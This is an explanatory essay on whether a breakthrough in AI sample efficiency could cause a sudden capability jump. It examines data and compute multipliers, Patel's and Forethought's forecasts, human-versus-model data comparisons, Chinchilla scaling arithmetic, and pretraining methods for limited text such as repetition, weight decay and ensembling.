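# Could a breakthrough in sample efficiency cause a sudden jump in AI capability?

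## What sample efficiency is and what the forecast claims

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Current AI models have low sample efficiency. They train on far more text, and far more practice, than any person gets. Some forecasters expect researchers to find a learning method that closes much of this gap, and AI to improve abruptly when they do. The improvement would be abrupt, they argue, because developers already have large computing clusters, stored data and models in use across many industries, and a better learning method could draw on all of these at once.

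### How present models learn

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (also called weights), the numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a checker scores them. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

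"Data" therefore means tokens of text in pretraining, while in RL it means tasks, rollouts and the worked examples by human experts that enable a model to succeed on some of its attempts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes RL as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computation to find good attempts and then train the model to predict them. A single task can take hundreds or thousands of rollouts.

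After training, developers normally freeze the parameters and release the model. The model can still learn a task from material in the prompt, such as a few examples or a correction from the user. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the parameters. Continual learning would be lasting improvement from experience after release.

### Saving data and saving computation

A method's data multiplier is the amount of data a stated baseline needs to reach a given performance, divided by the amount the method needs to reach it. If the baseline needs 1 billion tokens to reach some score and the new method needs 100 million, the multiplier is 10.

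A real case comes very close to those figures. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Slowrun, a challenge to reach the lowest prediction error on held-out text using 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. The paper converts an error into a multiplier by taking the number of tokens a reference recipe needs to reach the same error and dividing it by 100 million. Eight models trained separately on the text, with their predictions averaged, matched the reference recipe trained on 996.5 million tokens, a multiplier of 9.96. A more elaborate scheme, in which each model learns partly from the one before it, raised the multiplier to about 12.9.

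Any such multiplier depends on how performance is measured and, just as much, on the baseline. When Mandal and colleagues scored their best system on three sets of test questions instead of on prediction error, the multiplier rose from 12.9 to 16. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates a multiplier of 5.17 for its best recipe on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. But its baseline was already trained on the same text several times, with the number of passes tuned, so comparing 5.17 with 12.9 doesn't show which method is better.

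The compute multiplier is the equivalent measure for computation. It is how many times less computation a new method needs than the baseline. The term comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he gives the example of a twofold multiplier, which lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task with $5 million of training instead of $10 million. He says the leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10.

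A method can improve one multiplier and worsen the other. In the Slowrun case, each of the eight models trained on the 100 million tokens 32 times, for a total of 256 passes and 25.6 billion tokens processed. One model trained once on a billion fresh tokens would have processed about a twenty-fifth as many. For models of equal size, a data multiplier of 10 therefore came with a compute multiplier of roughly 0.04. The system that reached a data multiplier of 12.9 took 960 passes.

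Developers often make the opposite trade, using much more data in training to save computation each time someone uses the model. Kim and colleagues point out that the standard rule for getting the most out of a training budget calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use 2,000.

The forecast depends on both the data multiplier and the compute multiplier. Suppose a method had a data multiplier of 1,000 and a compute multiplier of 0.001. It could be very useful in a field with few records to learn from, but no developer could rebuild a leading model with it on existing machines, because doing so would take a thousand times the computation. A sudden general gain requires a method that saves data and needs no more computation than existing clusters can supply.

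Definitions of sample efficiency also vary in what they count as data. The research group Forethought, which published one of the fullest versions of the forecast, counts only the real-world data that an AI needs to learn a job. By that definition, a model that turns ten real examples into ten thousand practice problems and learns from those has become more sample efficient, even though it has processed more material than before. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also uses "sample efficiency" to cover generalisation, which is how well a skill learned in one situation carries over to another. In practice, generalisation is hard to distinguish from sample efficiency in the narrower sense, because a weakness in either leads to poor performance where data are scarce.

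### Learning efficiently and learning continually

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets from each example. It differs from continual learning, which means the learner keeps learning after release, and a system could have either one without the other. A developer might update a model every night on the day's work, making it a continual learner, yet need ten thousand corrections to change one habit. Another model might master a language from a single shelf of books but learn nothing after release.

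Current models can learn from little data and can retain what they learn, but not through the same process. In-context learning is already much more sample efficient than training from scratch, in Forethought's judgment, but it does not last. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first several suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model the result, its next suggestions were good, but it lost everything it had picked up about his style when the session ended. Written notes helped only partly. A coding assistant that summarised its own sessions would undo an earlier improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Training changes the parameters lastingly, but it takes a great deal of data. The forecasters have in mind a method that learns as readily as a model does within a session and retains what it learns.

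Continual learning also has problems that better sample efficiency would not necessarily solve. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Even if he is right, curing it would not by itself enable a model to learn a new task from five examples.

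Forecasters often treat learning on the job and learning from few examples as one ability, partly because people have both and a new employee shows them together, and partly because most jobs supply only a handful of examples of any one thing. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that nobody would gain by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for each of the hundred small judgments in a working day. A model that learns on the job but needs thousands of examples could not learn from most of that work.

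There is another reason the jump needs both abilities. With efficient learning alone, developers could get a large gain by retraining their models on data they already have, but the models would then stop improving until the next round of training. With continual learning alone, models would keep learning from experience after release, but too slowly to look like a jump.

### Patel's forecast

The forecast in its present form dates from June 2025. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) mostly argued for patience about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He thought that if progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because the models could not build up experience the way an employee does. For the same reason, he predicted "a huge discontinuity in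 the value of the models" once continual learning, the ability to build up experience in this way, is solved.

In Patel's scenario, copies of one model would take different jobs across the economy, each would learn its job as a person does, and the developer would merge what they learned. One AI would in effect learn every job at once, and Patel thought it might quite rapidly become a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, without any further algorithmic advance. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

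The same essay contains a reservation that people who repeat the forecast tend to omit. Patel did not expect a company to announce one day that it had solved the problem. Competition pushes companies to release new methods early, so he expected broken first versions and "lots of heads up". In December 2025 he compared continual learning with in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown to be powerful in 2020 and which researchers were still improving five years later. He now expected human-level continual learning to take perhaps another five to ten years after the first partial versions. He expected rivals to copy each step, and he no longer predicted runaway gains for whoever came first. He made an exception for a complete solution that arrived without warning, but he did not expect one.

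By June 2026, Patel had shifted his emphasis to sample efficiency. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he treats it as one definition of intelligence. He doubts that training has become much more sample efficient in recent years and thinks most of the improvement came from more and better data. He says the leading companies hope to automate AI research first and leave the problem of sample efficiency to the automated researchers. Forethought based its September 2026 forecast on that sequence. It expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI software drive accelerating progress with little growth in hardware. This would produce a learning method at least as sample efficient as people are, and Forethought guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year.

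### How large a jump is

Words such as "abrupt" and "huge" are vague without a unit. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the research project AI Impacts, uses years of progress. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the earlier trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. For example, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. The estimated size depends on how the old trend is extended, which is a matter of judgment.

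Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a compute multiplier of 10, the largest he says companies find, equals about 1.7 years of progress. A ten-year discontinuity, which AI Impacts regards as rare in any technology, would take a multiplier of about a million.

Whether there is a jump also depends on the measure. Patel's sentence was about the value of the models. Value can jump while ability improves steadily, if employers have little use for an AI that learns a job almost well enough but a great deal of use for one that is slightly better. AI Impacts also excludes measures that go from zero to something, because by its method the first example of anything would count as infinitely many years of progress. The first AI to learn on the job as a person does would therefore be a discontinuity only if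 it raised a broader measure that was already changing, such as the share of paid work AI can do.

Arguments about sudden progress often confuse two events, a jump that produces very capable AI and explosive progress that starts from it. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with naming the first. Patel's original forecast included some of both, with a leap in value when models begin to learn on the job and then rapid growth as they accumulate experience.

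### The links of the forecast

Taken apart, the forecast is a chain of five claims.

1. **There is room to improve.** Present methods need much more data than a learner has to need. People are the usual proof, if the comparison between a person and a model is a fair one.
2. **A method can be found.** Researchers, human or automated, can discover an algorithm that closes much of the gap and works on tasks of real value, at a bearable cost in computation.
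3. **It arrives quickly.** Most of the improvement comes in one step, or in a few steps so close together that the old trend cannot absorb them.
4. **It releases a latent gain.** Existing compute, data and experience could yield much more capability under the better method than they yield now, and developers can collect the difference without first building or gathering much that is new.
5. **Deployed copies add to it.** Once at work, the models keep learning, and what one copy learns becomes available to the others.

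One of these claims can be false even if the others are true. Patel still thinks that the gap is large and that it could be closed, but he no longer thinks it would close all at once. If he is right, AI could still come to learn as efficiently as people do, but through a series of improvements that each look like an ordinary year's progress. Pooling experience across copies would not easily make that progress sudden. AI Impacts observes that developers can copy any software cheaply, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already running everywhere. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

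## How much more data AI needs than people do

If people learn from far less data than AI models do, a better learning method must be possible. The usual evidence for this gap is a count of words. In his June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a child who is awake 16 hours a day takes in roughly 200 million words by age 18, over about 105,000 waking hours. Patel counts each word as one token, which makes little difference at this scale. He estimates that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

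A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read 50,000 times as much as the person, and one trained on 100 trillion has read 500,000 times as much. Patel says the gap is close to a million times, a ratio that would take 200 trillion tokens to reach. According to their developers' published figures, Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, or 180,000 and 200,000 times the person's total.

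Older comparisons give smaller ratios. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire a language and that models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. In BabyLM, the competition behind that paper, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Its organisers cite Chinchilla, a 2022 model trained on 1.4 trillion words, about 14,000 for each word a 13-year-old has heard. The ratio has grown more than tenfold since Chinchilla because developers had more text to use and because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, not because models have become worse at learning.

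The ratio of the words a model trains on to the words a person encounters also doesn't show how much less data a better method would need, because the model and the person end up with different abilities. A leading model can write code in a dozen programming languages and summarise medical research in Polish, and no 18-year-old can do all of that. Models are also better than people at predicting the next word of a text.

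### Driving and robot arms

Single skills allow a closer comparison. Patel points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of general physical experience, he writes, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data to train their self-driving cars.

Samuel Knoche argues against such comparisons in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. He reports that Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software on, and that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves. At 30 miles an hour, the Tesla total is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old, which fits Patel's estimate. The Waymo total is only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, although Waymo also trains its software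 on billions of simulated miles. These ratios are rough, because a company need not train on every mile its cars drive. Both companies also want a safer driver than a teenager with 20 hours of practice, and the network has to be small enough to run on a car's computer. Small networks generally need more data than large ones to do equally well.

Patel's other example is the remote control of robots. A person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but Patel judges that these do not enable AI to perform complex, open-ended tasks. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for a particular robot's body, so the operator must be adapting a general skill at handling things. But people take years to build that skill, and Patel's estimate of a few hours does not include those years.

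### What people bring to a new task

Knoche's main objection is that the most striking ratios compare an experienced person with an untrained network. He describes new drivers as people "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Fine-tuning is a short period of extra training after a long one. Much of new drivers' apparent speed at learning comes from reusing priors, the knowledge and expectations they already have about objects, distances and other people.

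Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much priors matter. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, collects a key and reaches a door. Players got no instructions, and the game gave no reward until they finished. The researchers then changed how the game looked, or how its controls and ladders worked, while keeping its underlying structure and shortest route the same. They recruited 120 new players online for each version.

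| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed, or the whole screen rotated | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures that disguise ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading objects, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
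| Disguised ladders and platforms, each with a different texture | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All the cues about objects masked together | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the object cues masked, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and their movements became almost random. Many gave up, so the researchers raised the pay. Many who finished said they managed it only by memorising the game.

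Dubey and colleagues also tested an RL agent with a built-in drive to explore. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when changed textures hid what things were. The agent took about 4 million either way. In further tests, it took longer only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in preference for visual similarity.

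These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from familiar cues. The agent needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people in the ordinary small game, and about 600 times as many when the game no longer looked familiar. In the larger game, masking all the object cues slowed people elevenfold. If it slowed them equally in the small game, the agent would still need about 120 times as many key presses as people.

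That remainder reflects more than learning ability. The players in the hardest version still knew that games have goals, that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The AI agent in the experiment is also a 2018 design, and later ones learn faster. The experiment supports Knoche's claim that priors explain a large part of how fast people learn, but it can't show that they explain all of it.

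### Evolution and the genome

Some human priors may be inborn. Dubey and colleagues note that infants already expect objects to move as connected wholes at two months, but only learn to recognise particular objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. In their video game experiment, hiding which things were objects also slowed players more than any other single change. If evolution supplied such priors over hundreds of millions of years, counting only what a person sees in a lifetime leaves out most of the training.

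Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of only four. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces. The equivalent of training the parameters still happens during a person's life.

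This rules out inherited detailed knowledge, but even a small amount of inherited information could greatly reduce the data people need. For example, a tendency to investigate anything that stands out might take very little space in a genome, and players took four times as long when that tendency didn't help them.

More important for the forecast, whatever evolution contributed fits in under a gigabyte. Researchers could in principle find something equivalent and write it into a program, which would close evolution's share of the gap. Knoche cautions that finding some parts might take a long and expensive search, because evolution tested each design over whole lifetimes. Other parts, such as curiosity, may be simple enough to rediscover.

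### How much the senses add

A child also sees, hears and touches. Knoche argues that children learn most of a word's meaning this way and attach the word afterwards, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out meanings from how words occur together. He estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. Forty trillion tokens of text, at 4 bits each, hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model, and the other senses might double the child's total.

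Patel estimates that the same experience amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would still have had 400 times as much data as the person. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and it is unclear how much of what a child sees teaches them anything.

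People who lack a sense provide evidence that doesn't depend on the conversion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views Knoche's essay disputes, thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, though he says he has not checked the figure. He argues that people blind from birth, and people both deaf and blind, are still about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that directly involve the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, is more guarded, saying that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

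The argument is strong evidence that people don't need a huge volume of visual data to become intelligent, but weaker evidence that they don't need some rich experience of the world. A blind child still hears, touches and moves. If Knoche is right that the other senses together carry about as much information as vision, blindness removes only about half of the child's sensory information. A deaf child who signs from birth still receives a full language by sight, and Patel doesn't count the words such a child takes in. People who are both deaf and blind are the hardest case for Knoche, because they learn almost entirely through touch and movement.

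### Models trained on a child's share of words

Another approach is to give a model only as many words as a child hears and test what it learns. The BabyLM competition has done this every year since 2023. Its main track allows 100 million words and a smaller track allows 10 million. Since 2025, the rules have also limited entrants to ten passes over their text.

The best models come close to much larger ones on grammar. The BLiMP test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, and a model scores when it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), which has the latest full results, reports that some entries were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Llama models of that size trained on trillions of tokens, so most of that text evidently does little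 for the grammar that BLiMP measures.

The small models did much worse elsewhere. They fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks, even after extra training on those tasks. On a test of everyday world knowledge, they scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. They also did not reliably develop in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more text than a model would see in ten passes over 100 million words.

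Progress from one year to the next was small. In the main track, the best entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while versions of the previous year's winner, retrained under the new limits, scored up to 63.0. In the 10-million-word track the new winner was ahead by one point, 58.3 to 57.3.

Even the grammar results look weaker beside children's. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed models from BabyLM and related studies and found that none trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level on any grammar test. The best scored 86% on BLiMP, against roughly 90% for an individual adult. On rarer constructions, which some linguists cite as evidence that grammar is partly innate, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Models trained on this little text hardly beat chance at forming questions,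 and more text within the 100-million-word limit did not help. Children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

A child hears those words while looking at things and talking to people, so the comparison is still uneven. BabyLM has tried adding images and interaction, with little success so far. The 2025 track for models trained on both images and text drew one entry, which scored below both baselines, though Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the track's design was partly to blame. In another track, a small model practised with feedback from a larger one, which worked less well than ordinary training on text. *The BabyVLM Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2026) is due to open a separate competition on whether connecting language to other senses reduces the data a model needs.

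Children also choose what to explore and ask questions about it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that this could in theory explain the entire gap, because a learner who picks the most informative examples may need far fewer of them. But the essay describes the examples children actually choose as unimpressive.

In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) report a BabyLM entry that ranked first in the new multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. Part of the improvement came from text that a large language model had summarised and translated. The large model had been trained on far more than 100 million words, and some of what it learned may have reached the small model through the rewritten text. The word limit therefore does not count all the data behind the result.

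BabyLM entrants mostly work on university budgets, so a leading AI company might get better results from 100 million words. Still, four years of attempts have not produced a text model that uses language as well as a five-year-old after training on only as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

### Learning one more skill

Knoche's objection about priors is weaker for models that have finished pretraining, since they already have a great deal of general knowledge. Patel argues that these models still learn slowly. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, while developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they add to a model. The experts write example solutions, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. Patel mentions one job listing for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. A student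 might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in RL gets far more problems and works through each one far more often.

If the numbers are right, they are the best evidence that people have a better learning method and not just a better starting point. But Patel infers them from job listings and the revenue of the companies that supply the experts, which reflect how much data developers buy. A developer with millions of customers has good reason to buy more examples than its model needs for basic competence, because the model must also handle unusual cases reliably. Patel cites no experiment comparing how many examples a pretrained model and an educated adult need to learn the same new skill to the same standard.

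Knoche points out that in-context learning often lets a leading model use a new notation correctly after seeing it once, so Patel's argument applies mainly to learning that has to last and to skills too large to explain in a prompt.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare only a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's data, because the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. He proposes a comparison in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says no existing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person this way. If one could, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

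Knoche agrees that researchers still lack a few algorithmic ideas, but he doubts that having them would make the job so easy, partly because the resulting network might be too big for a car. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of a known method, which plans using a learned simulator of its surroundings, could match human driving after training on about two years of varied driving. Two years around the clock is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the teenager's 30, although the system would start without the teenager's childhood experience. Both men are guessing, since neither can point to an experiment that has tested this. Companies would profit enormously from such a shortcut but still collect data over millions of miles, which favours Byrnes's view.

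### The part of the gap that remains

Given these objections, the millionfold figure overstates how much more data AI needs than people do. Much of the difference arises because models learn a wider range of things than a person does, and because developers are willing to train on more text when it is cheap. Another part is general experience, which people also take years to acquire and which models already get from pretraining, without any new method.

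People still gain more lasting skill than AI does from a few examples, once both already know a good deal. AI probably also needs more experience to build that general knowledge in the first place, though the uncertainty about sensory data makes this harder to establish. A breakthrough could narrow either gap.

Nobody has measured the remaining gap well. The game experiment suggests a factor of about 100 after allowing for the prior knowledge it masked, and Tesla's mileage suggests a few thousand after allowing for a teenager's lifetime of experience. Both figures are crude, and neither comes from office work, which Patel's forecast is mainly about. But a factor of 100 is still about eight times the multiplier of 12.9 that Mandal and colleagues reached on a fixed body of text.

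## Getting more out of a fixed body of text

Developers can narrow the gap by getting more out of the text they already have. This becomes more attractive every year because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how good a model could become with a fixed body of text and unlimited computation.

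### The most that size can save

The most familiar use for extra computation is a larger model. To predict what a larger model would gain, researchers use a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about one in twenty.
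- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, each seen once.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and B set how much loss comes from having too few parameters and too little data.
- α and β set how quickly those two losses shrink as N and D grow.

An infinitely large model would remove the A/N^α term but leave B/D^β unchanged. The law therefore limits how much data a developer can save by making a model larger.

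1. Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. A model with this balance is compute-optimal.
2. In a compute-optimal model, A/N^α is therefore β/α times as large as B/D^β, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. An infinitely large model trained on a smaller amount of data, D′, has a loss of only B/D′^β above E. It matches the compute-optimal model when B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
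4. Rearranging gives the saving: D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the experiments, found the original fit faulty and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis refitted the law to models of up to 600 million parameters in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). Their exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, give a factor of 8.5 again, and the ends of their confidence intervals give factors from 6 to 13. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel rounds the factor to 10.

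These figures apply to a developer who starts from a compute-optimal model. A small model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual 20, has too few parameters for its data. By the same law, an infinitely large model could match it with about 140 times less data. Returning to a compute-optimal size accounts for a factor of about 16 of that reduction. Leading models probably have less to gain this way, since on Patel's figures a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens has 20 tokens per parameter.

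### Is the brain efficient because it is large?

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger than a model with 5 trillion parameters, and its size might explain why people learn from so little data. If so, developers could reach human sample efficiency by building larger versions of their current models.

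By a rough estimate from the Chinchilla law, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would cut the data it needs for the same loss by a factor of about 4.5. Even if each synapse were worth thousands of parameters, the factor could not exceed about 8.5. The comparisons with people in video games and driving suggest that models need 100 to a few thousand times as much data as people do. Patel concludes that human learning must follow a different scaling law.

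His conclusion depends on applying the law far outside the range where anyone has tested it. The law describes one training recipe and one pass over fresh text. A person who has taken in 200 million words has about 500,000 synapses per word. A compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, and even the deliberately oversized models in recent experiments have about 18 parameters per token.

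In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, passing over the text several times. Having 400 million tokens instead of 100 million lowered the loss more for large models than for small ones, whereas under the Chinchilla law the reduction would be the same at every size. They propose a different formula, SoftQ, in which the benefit of more data depends on model size, and vice versa. Their result further weakens the brain-size argument, because it means extra parameters help least where data are scarce.

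A different training method might make better use of a network's size. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains are enormously oversized networks that learn in large, rough steps from a small and varied set of experiences. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but would eventually generalise much better than current models. If so, size would be essential to human learning, but would help only with the right training. The essay suggests testing this on models with trillions of parameters, and calls its own proposal "unlikely".

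Byrnes thinks the brain-size story is wrong, though he grants that it is coherent and popular, because brains differ from language models in too many other ways. Brains keep learning throughout life, they plan using a model of the world, and their cortical circuits look nothing like a language model's layers.

The law also covers only next-token prediction, at which models already beat people. People are better at using what they have read, and a model that reached the same loss with less data might still not match them at that. The Chinchilla calculation is good evidence that enlarging present models won't close the gap, but it doesn't set a limit for other methods.

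In theory, the limit for other methods is much higher. Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner from the 1960s, considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives simpler ones more weight. It needs very little data unless the thing to be learned is very complex, but it requires infinite computation. Mandal and colleagues say it inspired their work on Slowrun, the challenge to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens. They treat extra computation as a way to consider more explanations of the same text.

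### Repeating the text

The simplest way to use more computation on the same text is to train on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades. Too many passes make the model worse because it starts to memorise its training text, which is called overfitting. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, the loss fell over the first passes and then rose. Larger models helped little. Increasing the size tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

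The four-pass rule also seems to depend on scale. Qin and colleagues changed the Chinchilla law to give each repeated token a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as good as a fresh token. They estimated this value from models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The value falls with each further pass, so even endless repetition is worth only a limited amount of fresh text. That limit is lower for larger models and for models that already have plenty of text for their size.

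At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that repeating the text endlessly helps a model with 600 million parameters about as much as adding new text four times the length of the original. The equivalent amount of new text falls to about twice the original length at 3 billion parameters and little more than half at 70 billion. The figures for the two larger models are extrapolations and very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the largest developers would gain little from ordinary repeated training on their text.

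Repetition may not explain how people learn so much in a limited time either. Byrnes doesn't think it does, because replaying a memory takes attention away from new experience. He accepts that repeated passes help when data are scarce and computation is plentiful.

### Discouraging memorisation

Developers can get more from repeated text if they stop the model from memorising it. Methods for doing this are called regularisation. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that only the parameters the data keep reinforcing stay large.

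Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay is much too weak when text is scarce. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the standard one. When they tuned weight decay and the number of passes together, larger models always did better, and the loss approached 3.43 as size increased. Without the stronger weight decay, their lowest loss was 3.75. They estimate a data multiplier of 2.29 for an infinitely large model and 2.09 for the largest one they trained.

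Poorly tuned weight decay in ordinary models also explains most of the advantage that earlier studies found for diffusion language models when text is limited. Diffusion models learn by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage at 257 million parameters, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. When they gave both models strong weight decay, the diffusion model improved to 3.48 and the ordinary model to 3.42. That makes them about equal, since the method of scoring diffusion models can overstate their loss.

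Hiding tokens still helped a little. Xu and colleagues had ordinary models predict each text twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. Adding this to strong weight decay helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. The improvement grew with model size, from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion.

### Averaging many models

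An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, with their predictions averaged. Kim and colleagues found that the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models approaches 3.34 as more models are added, while the loss of a single model approaches 3.43 as its size increases. Three of the small models together had a loss below 3.43. Ensembling can therefore get more out of a fixed text than making a single model larger.

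Kim and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) to explain why ensembles help. A text usually contains several clues to what comes next. A single model tends to rely on one kind of clue, while models that start from different random weights come to rely on different ones. The training settings that worked best for ensemble members fit this explanation. Members made twice as many passes over the data as the best single model and used half as much weight decay, so each overfitted a little more. These settings lowered the limit of the ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27.

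Making the ensemble members larger as well as more numerous lowers the estimated limit to 3.17. Kim and colleagues' multiplier of 5.17 comes from this limit, so it applies to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75.

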